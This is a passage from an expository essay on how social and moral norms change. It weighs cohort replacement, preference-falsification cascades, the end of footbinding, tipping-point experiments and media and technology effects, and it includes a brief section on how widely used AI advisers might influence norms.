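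- within-cohort change = *b*₁ × (last survey year − first survey year)
- cohort replacement = *b*₂ × (rise in the average birth year)

In an invented survey covering twenty years, approval of some practice rises by 0.8 points a year among people born in the same year. That gives 0.8 × 20 = 16 points of within-cohort change. Approval is also 0.5 points higher for each later birth year, and the average birth year rises by 16, for example from 1950 to 1966. It rises by less than twenty because the average age also rises by four years. Replacement therefore adds 0.5 × 16 = 8 points, so approval rises by 24 points, two-thirds of it because people changed their minds.

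The method does not solve the age-period-cohort problem, because ageing affects both slopes. *b*₁ combines the effects of ageing and of the times, and *b*₂ is the cohort effect minus the ageing effect. If ageing lowered approval by 0.2 points a year in this example, the times would have to be raising it by 1.0 point a year, and the true difference between birth years would be only 0.3 points. The method would still produce the same split between 16 and 8.

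Opinion on same-sex marriage resembles the invented case. The sociologist Dawn Baunach attributed about one-third of the change from 1988 to 2006 to generational replacement, which leaves about two-thirds for people who changed their minds. A survey reported in Pew Research Center's *Growing Support for Gay Marriage* (2013) supports this, with 14% of all Americans, or 28% of supporters, saying they had changed their minds in favour. People remember their old opinions imperfectly, so the trend among the oldest Americans is better evidence. The Society Pages' *Same Sex, Different Attitudes* reports that support among those born between 1928 and 1945 rose from 17% in 2003 to 31% in 2013. Younger people could not have joined that group, though the deaths of some opponents may explain part of the rise.

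The balance between within-cohort change and cohort replacement can shift within a single trend. *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships* (Kranjac and Wagmiller, 2021) examines the share of Americans who say sex between two adults of the same sex is "not wrong at all", which rose from 11.8% in 1973 to 58.3% in 2018. Over the whole period, it attributes 27.2 points to within-cohort change and 17.4 to replacement. These don't add up exactly to the observed rise because straight lines fit the data imperfectly. The yearly rates below are the paper's totals divided by the length of each period.

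| Period | Within-cohort change, points | Per year | Replacement, points | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | −4.6 | −0.26 | 4.8 | 0.27 |
| 1991–2002 | 9.6 | 0.87 | 4.9 | 0.45 |
| 2002–2018 | 21.0 | 1.31 | 8.2 | 0.51 |

Until 1991 people grew slightly less accepting as they got older, but more accepting generations were replacing older ones, so average acceptance stayed nearly flat. Replacement never contributed much more than half a point a year, even when acceptance was rising fastest. Its estimated contribution over the full period fell by 46% once Kranjac and Wagmiller adjusted for changes in education, religious attendance, political views and other characteristics. Much of the gap between generations was therefore associated with differences in these characteristics, such as how many people had gone to college.

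Replacement explains more of some other trends. In 1972 over 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage, and three decades later so few did that the GSS dropped the question. Vaisey attributes about 85% of this change to cohort replacement. His figure is not strictly comparable with Baunach's because he uses a different model, which compares how much views vary between birth cohorts with how much they vary between survey years. From this and similar work he concludes that replacement accounts for most cultural change today, though strong public attention can override it, as it did with gay rights. Hout's results suggest a more even balance, since people born in the same years became more liberal on about half of the opinions he studied.

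Older Americans' views of unmarried couples living together also changed mostly through replacement. The share with a favourable view rose from 20% in 1994 to 46% in 2012. That is fast, but a group defined by age turns over much faster than the whole adult population. If later life lasts thirty years, 60% of the group is replaced in 18 years. People entered the group from middle age with the views they already held, though some may have changed their minds earlier, for example at forty.

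### How fast can replacement work?

If no adult ever changed their mind, the change in adults' average view would equal the share of adults replaced multiplied by the difference in average view between the newcomers and the people they replaced. Suppose adult life lasts sixty years, from 18 to 78, with equal numbers of people at every age. Newcomers would then replace half of all adults in thirty years.

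| Years | Share of adults replaced | Change if newcomers differ by 20 points | Change if they differ by 40 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 3 | 7 |
| 20 | 33% | 7 | 13 |
| 30 | 50% | 10 | 20 |
| 60 | 100% | 20 | 40 |

Immigration and uneven birth rates alter these figures somewhat, but the figures are good enough to test some claims. Replacement could plausibly produce all of Rosenfeld's median change of 7 points in thirty years, because that requires a gap of only 14 points between newcomers and the people they replace. But support for same-sex marriage rose by 47.6 points in the 28 years to 2016. Replacement alone would have required a gap of 102 points, and the maximum is 100, so even without a regression it is clear that many people changed their minds.

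Attitudes to marijuana are harder to explain with the settled model. Kiley found only weak signs of updating on legalisation and concluded that replacement had been the main driver in recent years. But Keskintürk and colleagues report that support rose from roughly 35% in 2006 to nearly 60% in less than ten years. A sixth of the adult population is replaced in ten years, so support would have risen by only 17 points even if every newcomer had favoured legalisation and everyone who died had opposed it. The panels also show support rising among the same individuals, which replacement can't explain. The three-interview test evidently can miss a good deal of lasting change, at least when many people move a little in the same direction.

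Generational replacement is slow to start changing average attitudes and slow to stop. If the youngest adults today are 20 points more accepting than the oldest, the average will keep rising for decades even if later generations are no more accepting than today's youngest adults. Vaisey and Kiley point out that this lag can keep a culture stable even while the information around people is changing. If a new influence affected only the young, a survey taken ten years after it appeared would show only a small part of its eventual effect on the average.

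### The impressionable years

Generational replacement can change a society's values only if generations differ when they reach adulthood and stay different afterwards. The *impressionable-years hypothesis*, which the social scientists Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin tested around 1990, offers a reason why they would. It holds that views change easily in youth and early adulthood and then harden. A milder alternative, the *increasing-persistence hypothesis*, holds that openness to change declines gradually throughout life.

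The GSS panels partly support the impressionable-years hypothesis. For the 108 measures that showed any sign of lasting change, Kiley and Vaisey tested whether younger adults accounted for more of the change, trying every cut-off age between 20 and 45. Age made a consistent difference on only 22. Younger people updated more on most of those, and on several, all evidence of lasting change disappeared after 30. These included whether people can be trusted, whether doctors should let incurable patients die, and whether respondents call themselves liberal or conservative. Views on health spending fitted the milder hypothesis better, because older people still updated, but less than younger people.

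Eight measures showed the reverse pattern, with older adults more likely to make lasting changes. One was whether ageing parents should live with their children, which few people have to think about at twenty. People of all ages made lasting changes in party identification. Keskintürk found that life events had similar effects regardless of the age at which people went through them.

The panels probably understate how much people's views change in youth, because the GSS interviews nobody under 18. Many of the 75 measures with no lasting change concern abortion, race, gender and civil liberties, and people may have settled their views on these before the first interview. The data are consistent with that explanation, but confirming it would require panels that begin in childhood. Kiley notes that studies following adolescents' political views are rare.

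The age at which views settle also affects how fast generational replacement can change average views. Suppose a new influence appears today and shapes only people under 18. In thirty years, they and those born later will make up all adults aged 18 to 47, or half of the adult population. If their views differ from those of older adults by 20 points, the average will have moved by 10. If the influence instead shapes everyone under 30, the affected group will include adults up to age 59, or 70% of the adult population, and the same difference will have moved the average by 14 points. How far today's children will differ from their parents is a separate question, as is whether AI can change the views of people already past thirty.

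## Why do some norms change suddenly?

The part of a norm that depends on people's expectations of one another can collapse within a few years, much faster than one generation replaces another.

### Hidden dissent

People sometimes profess a view they do not hold because they would lose friends or a job if they were honest. The economist Timur Kuran calls this *preference falsification*. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) uses it to explain why some revolutions come as a surprise. People who dislike their government hide it while the opposition looks weak, and their silence makes the opposition look weaker than it is. If a minor event then makes the opposition look slightly larger, more people openly join it, and a government that seemed secure may fall. Hardly anyone expected the collapse of communist governments across Eastern Europe later in 1989.

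The same process can end a moral norm. Suppose that in the town where every wedding has a hog roast, nine of ten guests would privately rather not eat it. Each has a *threshold*, the number of others she must see refusing before she refuses too. Her threshold may be low because she strongly dislikes pork or because she doesn't much mind teasing.

| Guest | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
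| Threshold at the first wedding | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | never refuses |
| Threshold at the second wedding | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | never refuses |

At the first wedding, A refuses the pork, but everyone else needs to see at least two refusals before refusing, so the other nine eat it. Before the second wedding, B's daughter becomes a vegetarian, and B now minds the teasing a little less. This time B joins A, their two refusals bring in C, three bring in D, and so on until only J is eating pork, although nobody's opinion of it has changed. If E had needed to see five refusals instead of four, only four people would have refused.

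The average threshold of the nine reluctant guests fell only from 4.1 to 4.0, so a survey of their private tastes would not have predicted the outcome. After the second wedding, J is the one with a reason to keep quiet, and the new norm, like the old one, may look more popular than it is.

Nobody can observe thresholds in advance, so the theory explains collapses afterwards better than it predicts them. It can also explain why almost any norm survives. Better evidence comes from comparing what people privately think with what they believe others think, as the 1972 study of landlords and unmarried couples did. A gap between the two shows that a norm is vulnerable, but not when it will fall. Kuran told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that people dislike falsifying their preferences, so they have a motive to stop once it seems safe.

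### Footbinding as a convention

A norm can also survive when people oppose it openly. For about a thousand years, Chinese mothers bent their young daughters' toes under the foot and wrapped them tightly until the foot set into a point some four inches long. Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, cites an estimate that perhaps one girl in ten died from it. Some parents thought the custom useless but followed it because they believed a daughter with natural feet could not marry properly. China's Manchu rulers tried and failed to abolish it in 1665 and 1847.

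Mackie treats footbinding as a convention, like driving on one side of the road. Sweden moved its traffic from the left to the right in 1967 by making everyone switch at the same hour. A religious party in Pakistan told the pious to drive on the right while everyone else kept left, and withdrew the decree within two weeks, after several serious accidents. A family that stopped binding on its own was in much the same position as those drivers, but the risk was that its daughter would not marry.

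In 1874 missionaries founded a society whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The promise about sons meant that daughters with unbound feet would have men to marry. Reformers outside the churches copied the technique, and a Chinese society founded in 1897 eventually had 300,000 members.

An example with invented numbers shows how a minority's pledge to stop footbinding could lead everyone else to stop. Let *x* be the share of other families who leave their daughters' feet natural. Suppose binding is worth 4*x* to a family, because bound feet stand out more when fewer girls have them. Natural feet are worth 10*x* − 3, because more families will accept a bride with natural feet as *x* grows.

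- When everyone else binds, binding is worth 0 and natural feet −3, so no family stops alone.
- If 30% of families stop together, natural feet are worth 0 to them, so they are no worse off than when everyone was binding. Binding would still pay slightly better (1.2), so it helps that the pledge is public and that breaking it would disgrace the family.
- Other families have no reason to follow until *x* reaches 50%, where the two choices are worth the same.
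- Now suppose the reformers persuade everyone that binding is worth one unit less and natural feet one unit more. The two choices are then equal at 17%. The 30% who have pledged already exceed that, so every other family does better by stopping too.

Opinions about feet have shifted modestly in this example, while the share of families who have stopped binding has gone from 30% to 100%.

Mackie reports that in Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, 99% of women had bound feet in 1889, 94% in 1899 and none in 1919. These are presumably birth years, since women whose arches had broken could not recover natural feet. Mackie doubts that modernisation in general was responsible, because other family customs changed later and more gradually. Urban families had largely given up footbinding by 1912, but in a survey of Chinese cities, parents had arranged 54% of the marriages between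 1900 and 1938.

### Or did factories end it?

The anthropologists Bossen and Gates, in *Bound Feet, Young Hands*, offer an economic explanation for the end of footbinding. They interviewed 1,800 elderly village women and concluded that mothers bound girls' feet to make them sit still and work with their hands. The practice lost its purpose when factory-made thread and cloth undercut what girls could make at home. One woman told them that when she was seven, her mother bound her feet in a buckwheat field, made her walk home and sat her down to spin. Her mother also said that with such big feet she would never find a husband's family, so the story fits both the economic explanation and the one based on marriage.

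Larger surveys support the economic account. *Economic correlates of footbinding* (Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips, 2018) analysed interviews with about 7,500 women from inland China. In Sichuan province, girls who did handwork for sale had about 65% higher odds of having bound feet than other girls of similar age and family wealth in the same county. The estimate for the other provinces was similar but less certain. Whether a girl had heard of a ban on footbinding made no detectable difference.

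The belief that footbinding helped girls marry was also mostly wrong, at least by the twentieth century. *Marriage Mobility and Footbinding in Pre-1949 Rural China* (Brown, Bossen, Gates and colleagues, 2012) reports that 99% of the women interviewed had married, though only 66% of those married by 1949 had ever had bound feet. Outside Sichuan, women with bound feet were no more likely than others to marry into a wealthier household.

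These findings damage Mackie's account less than they might seem to. A false belief can sustain a convention as well as a true one, and 36% of the women linked footbinding to marriage. Most of the women interviewed were also born after 1905, when the custom was already in decline. Many girls had natural feet by 1930, but in many places almost none would have had them in 1880. Mackie acknowledges a more serious problem, which is that the women Gates interviewed almost never recalled any campaign against footbinding. The pledge societies can hardly have persuaded villagers they never reached, although they may have influenced them indirectly through the cities.

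The economists Fan and Wu combine the two explanations in *The Shaping of a Gender Norm* (2023). In a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Some economics of foot binding* (2019), they attribute the decline of foot binding to a shrinking advantage in the marriage market and the rising cost of keeping women out of other work. This combined explanation seems the most plausible. Cheap thread gave families in a district a reason to stop, and shared expectations about marriage would explain why they stopped at about the same time and did not start again. In the coastal cities, mills and reform campaigns arrived in the same years, so their effects are very hard to separate.

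Force can also change a practice before people's values change. The share of women in Taiwan with bound feet fell from 68% in 1905 to 11% in 1920 (The Great Gender Divergence, *What led to the demise of foot binding*). The island's Japanese rulers banned binding in 1915 and made women who already had bound feet unwrap them (Taiwan Insight, *The Rise and Fall of Chánzú*, 2024). The anthropologist John Shepherd found that many of these women were mortified at the loss of prestige, according to a review of his book in the Taipei Times (2019).

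### How large a minority does it take?

Historians cannot rerun the end of footbinding with fewer reformers, but *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) describes a game that allowed a comparable test. The researchers put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired players at random and showed them a photograph of a face, and each typed a name for it. Both players earned 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. Players saw only their partner's answer, yet every group soon settled on a single name. Then a few confederates, whom the other players could not recognise, began typing the same alternative name in every round.

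In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of the players, an average of 6% of the others were using the new name at the end. In the five groups with 25% to 31% confederates, between 72% and 100% of the others adopted it. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference.

The tipping point depends on how people decide. Centola and colleagues could predict about 80% of players' choices by assuming each player used the name they had met most often in their last dozen or so rounds. In simulations of a large population following this rule, the tipping point was 24%. It rose to about 40% when the simulated players remembered a hundred rounds, and fell below 10% when they liked the new name twice as much as the old one. Centola and colleagues say they do not expect 25% to be universal.

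A naming game is a reasonable model of norms that mainly serve to coordinate people, such as how to address a stranger, but a poor model of most moral disputes. The players had no reason to care which name the group adopted, and nobody scolded the confederates for using the wrong one. A person who believes that abortion is murder is unlikely to accept it because a quarter of her acquaintances do. Moral disputes also tend to have committed minorities on both sides, whereas the game had only one. The experiment is good evidence that tipping points exist, but weak evidence of where the tipping point for a moral norm would be.

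### Why opinion on gay rights turned in the 1990s

American opinion on same-sex marriage changed over decades, much more slowly than the norm at the wedding, but the underlying moral attitude changed direction abruptly. The share of GSS respondents who called gay sex "always wrong" fell from 77.4% in 1991 to 66.1% in 1993. According to Rosenfeld, people aged around 20, 40 and 60 all began to grow more tolerant at about the same time. The two older groups had been growing less tolerant since the 1970s.

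Rosenfeld considers Bill Clinton's 1992 presidential campaign the most likely cause. People with no experience of an issue tend to follow political leaders, who until then had been hostile to gay people whenever they mentioned them at all. Clinton promised to let gay people serve in the armed forces, and his televised speech accepting the nomination described them as part of a common America. As president he signed measures that required gay soldiers to hide their sexuality and denied federal recognition to same-sex marriages, but public opinion kept growing more tolerant. The evidence for his influence is mostly timing, and surveys from 1991 and 1993 can't separate the campaign's effect from that of anything else that happened between them. Some of the 11-point drop may also have come from people admitting to a tolerance they already felt.

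Personal contact with gay people was also growing. The AIDS epidemic had pushed many gay men to organise and come out, and the share of Americans who reported having a gay or lesbian friend or acquaintance rose from 22.6% in 1985 to 67% in 2008. Rosenfeld estimates that having such a friend would raise a 35% chance of supporting same-sex marriage to 53%. Even if friendship caused that entire difference, it would have directly added only about 8 points to national support (an 18-point increase among the extra 44% of Americans with such a friend), while support rose by 27 points between 1988 and 2008. The direct effect is probably smaller, because gay people tended to come out to those they expected to be sympathetic. Contact could have had a larger effect indirectly, for example if people with gay friends went on to persuade their relatives.

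Campaigners also shifted the argument to love and commitment. Their opponents had long described homosexuality as an illness or a perversion. After same-sex couples began marrying in Massachusetts in 2004, activists introduced state legislators to married couples from their own districts, and attempts to overturn the new right failed. Greater funding can't explain the campaigners' success, because in the early 1990s the main national groups opposing gay rights raised more than ten times as much as those supporting them.

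The type of argument available to each side may help predict which side gains ground. *The connection between moral positions and moral arguments drives opinion change* (Pontus Strimling and colleagues, 2019) compared long-run trends in American opinion with the arguments that people considered relevant to each position. Positions better supported by arguments about harm and fairness tended to gain ground. Strimling and colleagues explain this by saying that almost everyone accepts such arguments, while appeals to authority, loyalty or purity persuade mainly conservatives. This would fit the slow change on abortion, where both sides can point to serious harm, and the growing disapproval of affairs, which hurt a spouse.

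The theory explains the direction of change better than its timing. The case for treating gay couples fairly was much the same in 1980 as in 1995, yet tolerance fell during the 1980s. People may also find an argument more relevant once its side has started to win, which would make the argument seem better at predicting the trend than it is.

### What a widely used adviser could affect

An AI adviser could change people's beliefs about what others think. If it tells a guest, rightly or wrongly, that most of the town secretly dislikes the hog roast, she may expect less teasing and refuse it sooner. But other guests don't see that conversation, so a cascade would still require people to refuse it in public.

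An AI system could also help people coordinate, as a pledge society does. Two families who consult the same system about a wedding may form similar ideas of what is normal without ever discussing it. If breaking with custom could harm them, though, each family would need some confidence that the other had received the same advice and would follow it.

AI systems would influence norms most directly through arguments and framing. A system that often discussed harm and fairness, but rarely tradition or loyalty, might speed up the trends that Strimling and colleagues describe. On unfamiliar questions, users might also treat its answers as they once treated a politician's cue. It cannot replace the experience of learning that a friend is gay, although it might affect whether the friend decides to come out.

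Factory-made thread may have helped to end footbinding by changing which kinds of work a family could live on. AI could also change norms in this way, regardless of what advice the systems gave.

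## Did earlier media and technologies change values?

New media usually reach rich and educated places first, and those places differ from poor villages in many other ways that affect people's values. Comparing viewers with non-viewers therefore reveals little about the medium's own effect. The best studies compare similar people in cases where an accident of timing or a random draw determined who got access.

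### Soap operas and family size in Brazil

Brazil's fertility rate fell from 5.8 children per woman in 1970 to 2.9 in 1991. The government had no policy of limiting births, and for some of that time advertising contraceptives was illegal. Over the same years, the share of households with a television rose from 8% to 81%, and most Brazilians watched the evening soap operas, or *novelas*, of a single network, Rede Globo.

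In *Soap Operas and Fertility*, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2008) coded the content of 115 novelas that Globo broadcast between 1965 and 1999. Among leading female characters aged 50 or younger, 72% had no children and 21% had one. The families were small partly because a plot built around four or five families becomes unmanageable if each has six children, and not because anyone was campaigning for family planning.

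Globo's signal reached four of Brazil's 3,659 census areas in 1970, 1,300 in 1980 and 3,147 in 1991. Governments awarded broadcasting licences largely as political favours, so local birth rates had little influence on where the signal expanded. Because it still reached developed areas first, La Ferrara and her co-authors compared the change in birth rates in each area after the signal arrived with the change over the same years in areas that did not yet have it.

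Where the Brazilian television network Globo was available, a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year was 0.6 percentage points lower, a reduction equal to 6% of the average chance. Two extra years of education were associated with a difference of about the same size. There was no detectable effect among women under 25, but the reduction was 8% among those aged 25 to 34 and 11% among those aged 35 to 44, so women were stopping having children earlier rather than starting later.

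Births did not begin to fall before Globo's signal arrived, and coverage in neighbouring areas had no effect on them. A rival network that showed imported Mexican and American programmes also had no significant effect, which suggests that time spent watching television does not explain the fall. Parents who could receive Globo were more likely to name children after novela characters, and births fell most among women close in age to that year's heroines. These findings make it likely that the stories themselves affected births.

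Globo's soap operas account for little of Brazil's fertility decline, though. The average number of children women had borne fell by 0.62 between 1970 and 1991, and La Ferrara and colleagues attribute about 0.03 of that, roughly a twentieth, to Globo in the areas it reached. That measure includes children born before the signal arrived, so it understates the eventual effect, but most of the decline clearly had other causes.

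The census also didn't measure attitudes. A couple may have valued family as much as their parents did and stopped at three children because they thought three could live better than six.

### Cable television in Indian villages

In *The Power of TV*, Robert Jensen and Emily Oster (2009) used data on attitudes from surveys conducted in 180 Indian communities each year from 2001 to 2003. During that period, 21 of the villages got cable television for the first time. Afterward, women in those villages were less likely to say that a husband may beat his wife or that they wanted their next child to be a boy, and they reported more say in household decisions. The effects appeared within a year, and some were as large as the difference associated with five years of schooling.

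That is remarkably fast for attitudes that many scholars trace to property rights and kinship. Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, reproduced most of the results from the original data but found several weaknesses. Answers to three of the six questions about wife-beating did not change with cable access. For the most influential question, interviewers had asked about a wife who took household money and spent it on herself, but it was reported as a question about a wife whose family had not provided the expected dowry of jewellery or money. In Tamil Nadu, about 80% of women approved of beating a wife for spending the money on herself, compared with 3.1% who approved when a national survey asked about dowry.

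Without that question, the effect shrank and was only marginally significant. Cable had no effect on the share of women who rejected beating in every circumstance. It also had no effect on women without education, who made up 53.8% of the sample.

In the World Bank's *How scientific are scientific replications?*, the economist Berk Özler defended the original study against an earlier version of the critique. He accused the replicators of searching for a specification in which the result failed, and quoted Jensen and Oster's reply that only one of 18 ways of constructing the index made the result statistically insignificant. He also pointed out that the replicators had run 54 subgroup tests without allowing for chance findings.

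Özler is right that the average effect survives most reasonable changes to the index. But the result rests on 21 villages and does not extend to uneducated women, so it is weak support for the claim that television transformed rural attitudes. Some women may also have learned from urban serials which answers sound respectable, in which case cable would have changed their idea of the norm before it changed their own views.

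### The dispute over *16 and Pregnant*

*16 and Pregnant*, a reality series that began on the American channel MTV in June 2009, followed teenagers through pregnancy and early motherhood. Kearney and Levine (2015), in *Media Influences on Social Outcomes*, estimated that it reduced teenage births by 4.3%. They compared local television markets by MTV's popularity before the series began, rather than comparing viewers with non-viewers, because girls already worried about pregnancy might have been more likely to watch. After the series began, teenage births fell further in markets where MTV had been more popular.

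This shows an effect of the series only if births in high-MTV and low-MTV markets would otherwise have moved in parallel. David Jaeger, Theodore Joyce and Robert Kaestner reproduced every result but challenged that assumption. When they repeated the calculation with false start dates, years before the series existed, some of those dates also produced an apparent fall in births. They also found that births among Black and Hispanic teenagers were already following different trends in the two kinds of market before 2009.

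In *Does Reality TV Induce Real Effects?* (2016), Kearney and Levine conceded that a test on data from 2002 to 2007 would fail, but argued that the years just before the series are what matter. For those years, they tested a false start date in 2008 and got an estimate of −1.3, compared with −3.6 for the real date. This result is less reassuring than it seems, because the 95% margin of error around the −1.3 runs from about −4.6 to +2.0, which includes the real estimate.

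In a later reply, *A Comment on Jaeger, Joyce, and Kaestner (2018)*, Kearney and Levine (2018) stressed that earlier trends were parallel among white teenagers, who account for much of the effect. Jaeger, Joyce, and Kaestner could make that result disappear by giving each market its own straight-line trend, but Kearney and Levine objected that this leaves too little variation to detect an effect.

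Kahn-Lang and Lang (2019), who were not part of the original debate, criticize how it was framed in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Differences-in-Differences*. They point out that parallel trends beforehand neither prove nor disprove that the trends would have stayed parallel. Researchers also need to explain why the places differed to begin with. In this case, they need to explain why MTV was popular in some markets, and why whatever made it popular there would not also have affected births during a deep recession.

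Even "parallel" is ambiguous when groups start at different levels. Suppose the probability of an event rises from 80% to 82% in one group, while another group starts at 50%. The second group would reach 52% if "parallel" means the same gain in percentage points, but 55% if it means that the same fraction (one tenth) of those without the event change.

An effect of the series is plausible but unproven. Even if real, it would be weak evidence of a change in values, because presumably few viewers had ever seen teenage motherhood as a goal. Kearney and Levine cite tweets along the lines of "watching 16 and Pregnant makes me want to take birth control", which suggests that viewers pictured the consequences more vividly but still wanted the same things as before.

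### A radio drama in Rwanda

Radio helped incite the 1994 Rwandan genocide, and an international tribunal later convicted the founders of the station responsible. Ten years after the genocide, a Dutch organisation launched a radio soap opera, *Musekeweya* ("New Dawn"), to promote reconciliation. It featured two fictional communities that stood for Hutus and Tutsis, since censors would not have allowed any mention of ethnicity. A boy and a girl from opposite sides fall in love and start a youth coalition for peace. Other characters explain directly how violence builds up and how people recover from trauma.

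The psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck tested a reconciliation drama in Rwanda in a year-long randomised experiment, reported in *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*. She randomly assigned about a dozen communities to hear either that drama or a similar one about health. Participants listened in groups, as Rwandans usually do.

The drama changed listeners' perceptions of what other Rwandans do and should do about intermarriage, open dissent and trust. It did little to change what they personally believed about prejudice, violence and trauma, though it explicitly aimed to teach them about these subjects. It also changed their behaviour. At the end, the researchers gave each community a stereo and a set of cassettes to share. The health groups tended to hand these to a local official, while the reconciliation groups argued about it and more often decided to manage them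 together.

In Rwanda, conduct changed without a change in belief, whereas most accounts of media influence assume that a message changes beliefs first and conduct follows. A father who still doubts that mixed marriages bring peace may let his daughter marry someone from another group once he thinks the neighbours will accept it. A broadcast can therefore weaken a norm within months even if a questionnaire about values detects no change. The change may also be easier to reverse, because a different broadcast could again alter what people expect their neighbours to accept.

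Paluck's experiment included so few communities that it could have missed modest changes in belief. Her listeners also heard the drama together and talked about it, so each knew that the neighbours had heard the same story. She identifies this group listening and discussion as a likely part of how the drama influenced them.

### Leaving Facebook and changing the feed on X

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid randomly chosen American users $102 each to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 congressional elections. This freed about an hour a day, some of which people spent watching television alone and some socializing with family and friends. They were slightly happier and knew less about the news. The policy views of Democrats and Republicans moved 0.16 standard deviations closer together, but their dislike of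 each other did not change detectably. Many had been spending more time on Facebook than they wanted to, and used it less after the experiment.

Allcott and colleagues note that a related index of polarisation rose by 0.38 SD between 1996 and 2018. Four weeks without Facebook reduced polarisation by about 40% of that amount. But the two indexes differ, and nobody knows how much of the reduction remained a year later, so it doesn't follow that a few months without Facebook would reverse the whole rise.

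The effect also did not reappear in a much larger experiment. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, by Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues, reports a 2020 experiment with about 35,000 people, some of whom stayed off one of the platforms for six weeks. Staying off either platform reduced political activity online, and staying off Facebook probably reduced knowledge of general news. Hostility between the parties and the distance between their policy views did not change measurably.

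Changing what people see on these platforms had equally little effect on their politics. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) showed Facebook and Instagram users the newest posts first, instead of an algorithmic feed, for three months around the same election. People spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political posts, but their polarisation and political knowledge stayed about the same. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023) cut the share of Facebook posts from like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable change in eight political attitudes. Meta, which owns both platforms, had temporarily adjusted its algorithm to limit misinformation around that election, so the comparison may understate the ordinary feed's effects.

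Two experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find changes in attitudes. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move hostile and antidemocratic political posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 users. After ten days, feelings towards the other party had shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale, warmer for users who saw fewer such posts and colder for those who saw more. Piccardi and colleagues equate this shift with about three years of change in American opinion. The comparison applies only to the size of the shift, because ten days is too short to tell whether it would last.

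The experiment most relevant to lasting change is reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), by Germain Gauthier, Roland Hodler and colleagues. In 2023 they randomly assigned American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched to the algorithmic feed moved towards conservative positions on several current questions, including policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Party identification and hostility between the parties did not change measurably.

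Switching the algorithm off had no comparable opposite effect. Users had begun following conservative activists while it was on, and they kept following them afterwards. This casts doubt on the usual interpretation of the null results from Facebook. If a platform's influence lasts because it has changed whom people follow and what they take for granted, removing the platform for six weeks will not reveal the effects of ten years of use.

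None of these experiments found a change in anything as general as a value priority, and most did not test for one. They also change one person's feed but not her friends' feeds. If social media shifts what a whole society considers normal, people who quit will still live among people who stayed, and comparing the two groups will miss that part of the effect.

### Change without a message

A technology can change morals even if it carries no stories or opinions. Danaher and Sætra (2023), in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, list six ways this happens. Technology can give people new options, make decisions easier or harder, make new kinds of relationship possible, change what people expect of each other within a relationship, shift power between them, or change how they perceive a situation.

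One example is the mechanical ventilator. It could keep a body alive after the brain had stopped working, which preserved organs that would once have been lost. Doctors and ethicists then had to decide whether to keep such patients on a ventilator for the sake of a transplant. Most accepted the practice, preferably with prior consent, and brain death came into use as a new definition of death.

Mobile phones changed an everyday norm about being reachable. When telephones were attached to the wall, anyone who was out had an excuse for not answering. Now people who choose to be unreachable may have to explain themselves, even though phone manufacturers never argued that they should.

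The taxonomy helps identify routes to moral change that a study of messages would miss, but it does not predict the size or direction of the change. Danaher and Sætra do not rank the mechanisms, and they also give ideology and institutions a role. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (2025) adds that a technology's moral effect depends on the concepts people use to interpret it, such as "brain death" or "reproductive autonomy". In *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs* (2022), Jeroen Hopster and colleagues also find several mechanisms at work in four historical cases of radical moral change.

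### Did the pill change sexual morals?

The contraceptive pill is the standard example of a technology that changed values. When sex before marriage often led to pregnancy, parents had a strong reason to teach their daughters that it was shameful. Reliable contraception lowered the risk, so parents had less reason to enforce the rule and put less effort into it. *From Shame to Game in One Hundred Years* (Fernández-Villaverde, Greenwood and Guner, 2014) presents a mathematical model of this argument. The pill also let a woman prevent pregnancy without her partner's cooperation, which changed the balance of power between them and what each could expect of the other.

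The timing partly fits the claim that the contraceptive pill changed sexual norms. American regulators approved the pill in 1960. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who called premarital sex wrong fell from 68% in 1969 to just under half in 1973, far too fast for generational replacement to explain. But behaviour had begun to change long before the pill. Fernández-Villaverde and his co-authors estimate that 6% of American women in 1900 had had premarital sex by the age of 19, compared with about 75% a century later, and much of that rise came before 1960. In their model, the rise results from better contraception of all kinds, including condoms.

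Stronger evidence comes from differences between American states. Until the late 1960s or early 1970s, many states required unmarried women under 21 to have a parent's consent to obtain the pill. States often ended this requirement by lowering the age of adulthood for unrelated reasons. Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz found in *The Power of the Pill* (2002) that women who had access earlier married later and more often entered professions such as law and medicine.

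Caitlin Knowles Myers's *The Power of Abortion Policy* (2017) re-examined the state laws and reached a different conclusion. She estimates that many women delayed marriage and motherhood because they had access to legal abortion, not because they had access to the pill. She does think trends in sexual behaviour suggest that the pill contributed to the sexual revolution. Both studies measured women's behaviour, not whether early access made people in one state more tolerant of premarital sex than people in another. The General Social Survey is of limited help with that question because it began only in 1972, when most of the legal differences were disappearing.

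Japan provides a rough check on the pill's role. It did not approve the pill for contraception until 1999, but surveys by the broadcaster NHK show that disapproval of premarital sex had been falling for decades before that. So the pill was not necessary for the change, though control over pregnancy in general may have been what mattered, since the Japanese had condoms and legal abortion.

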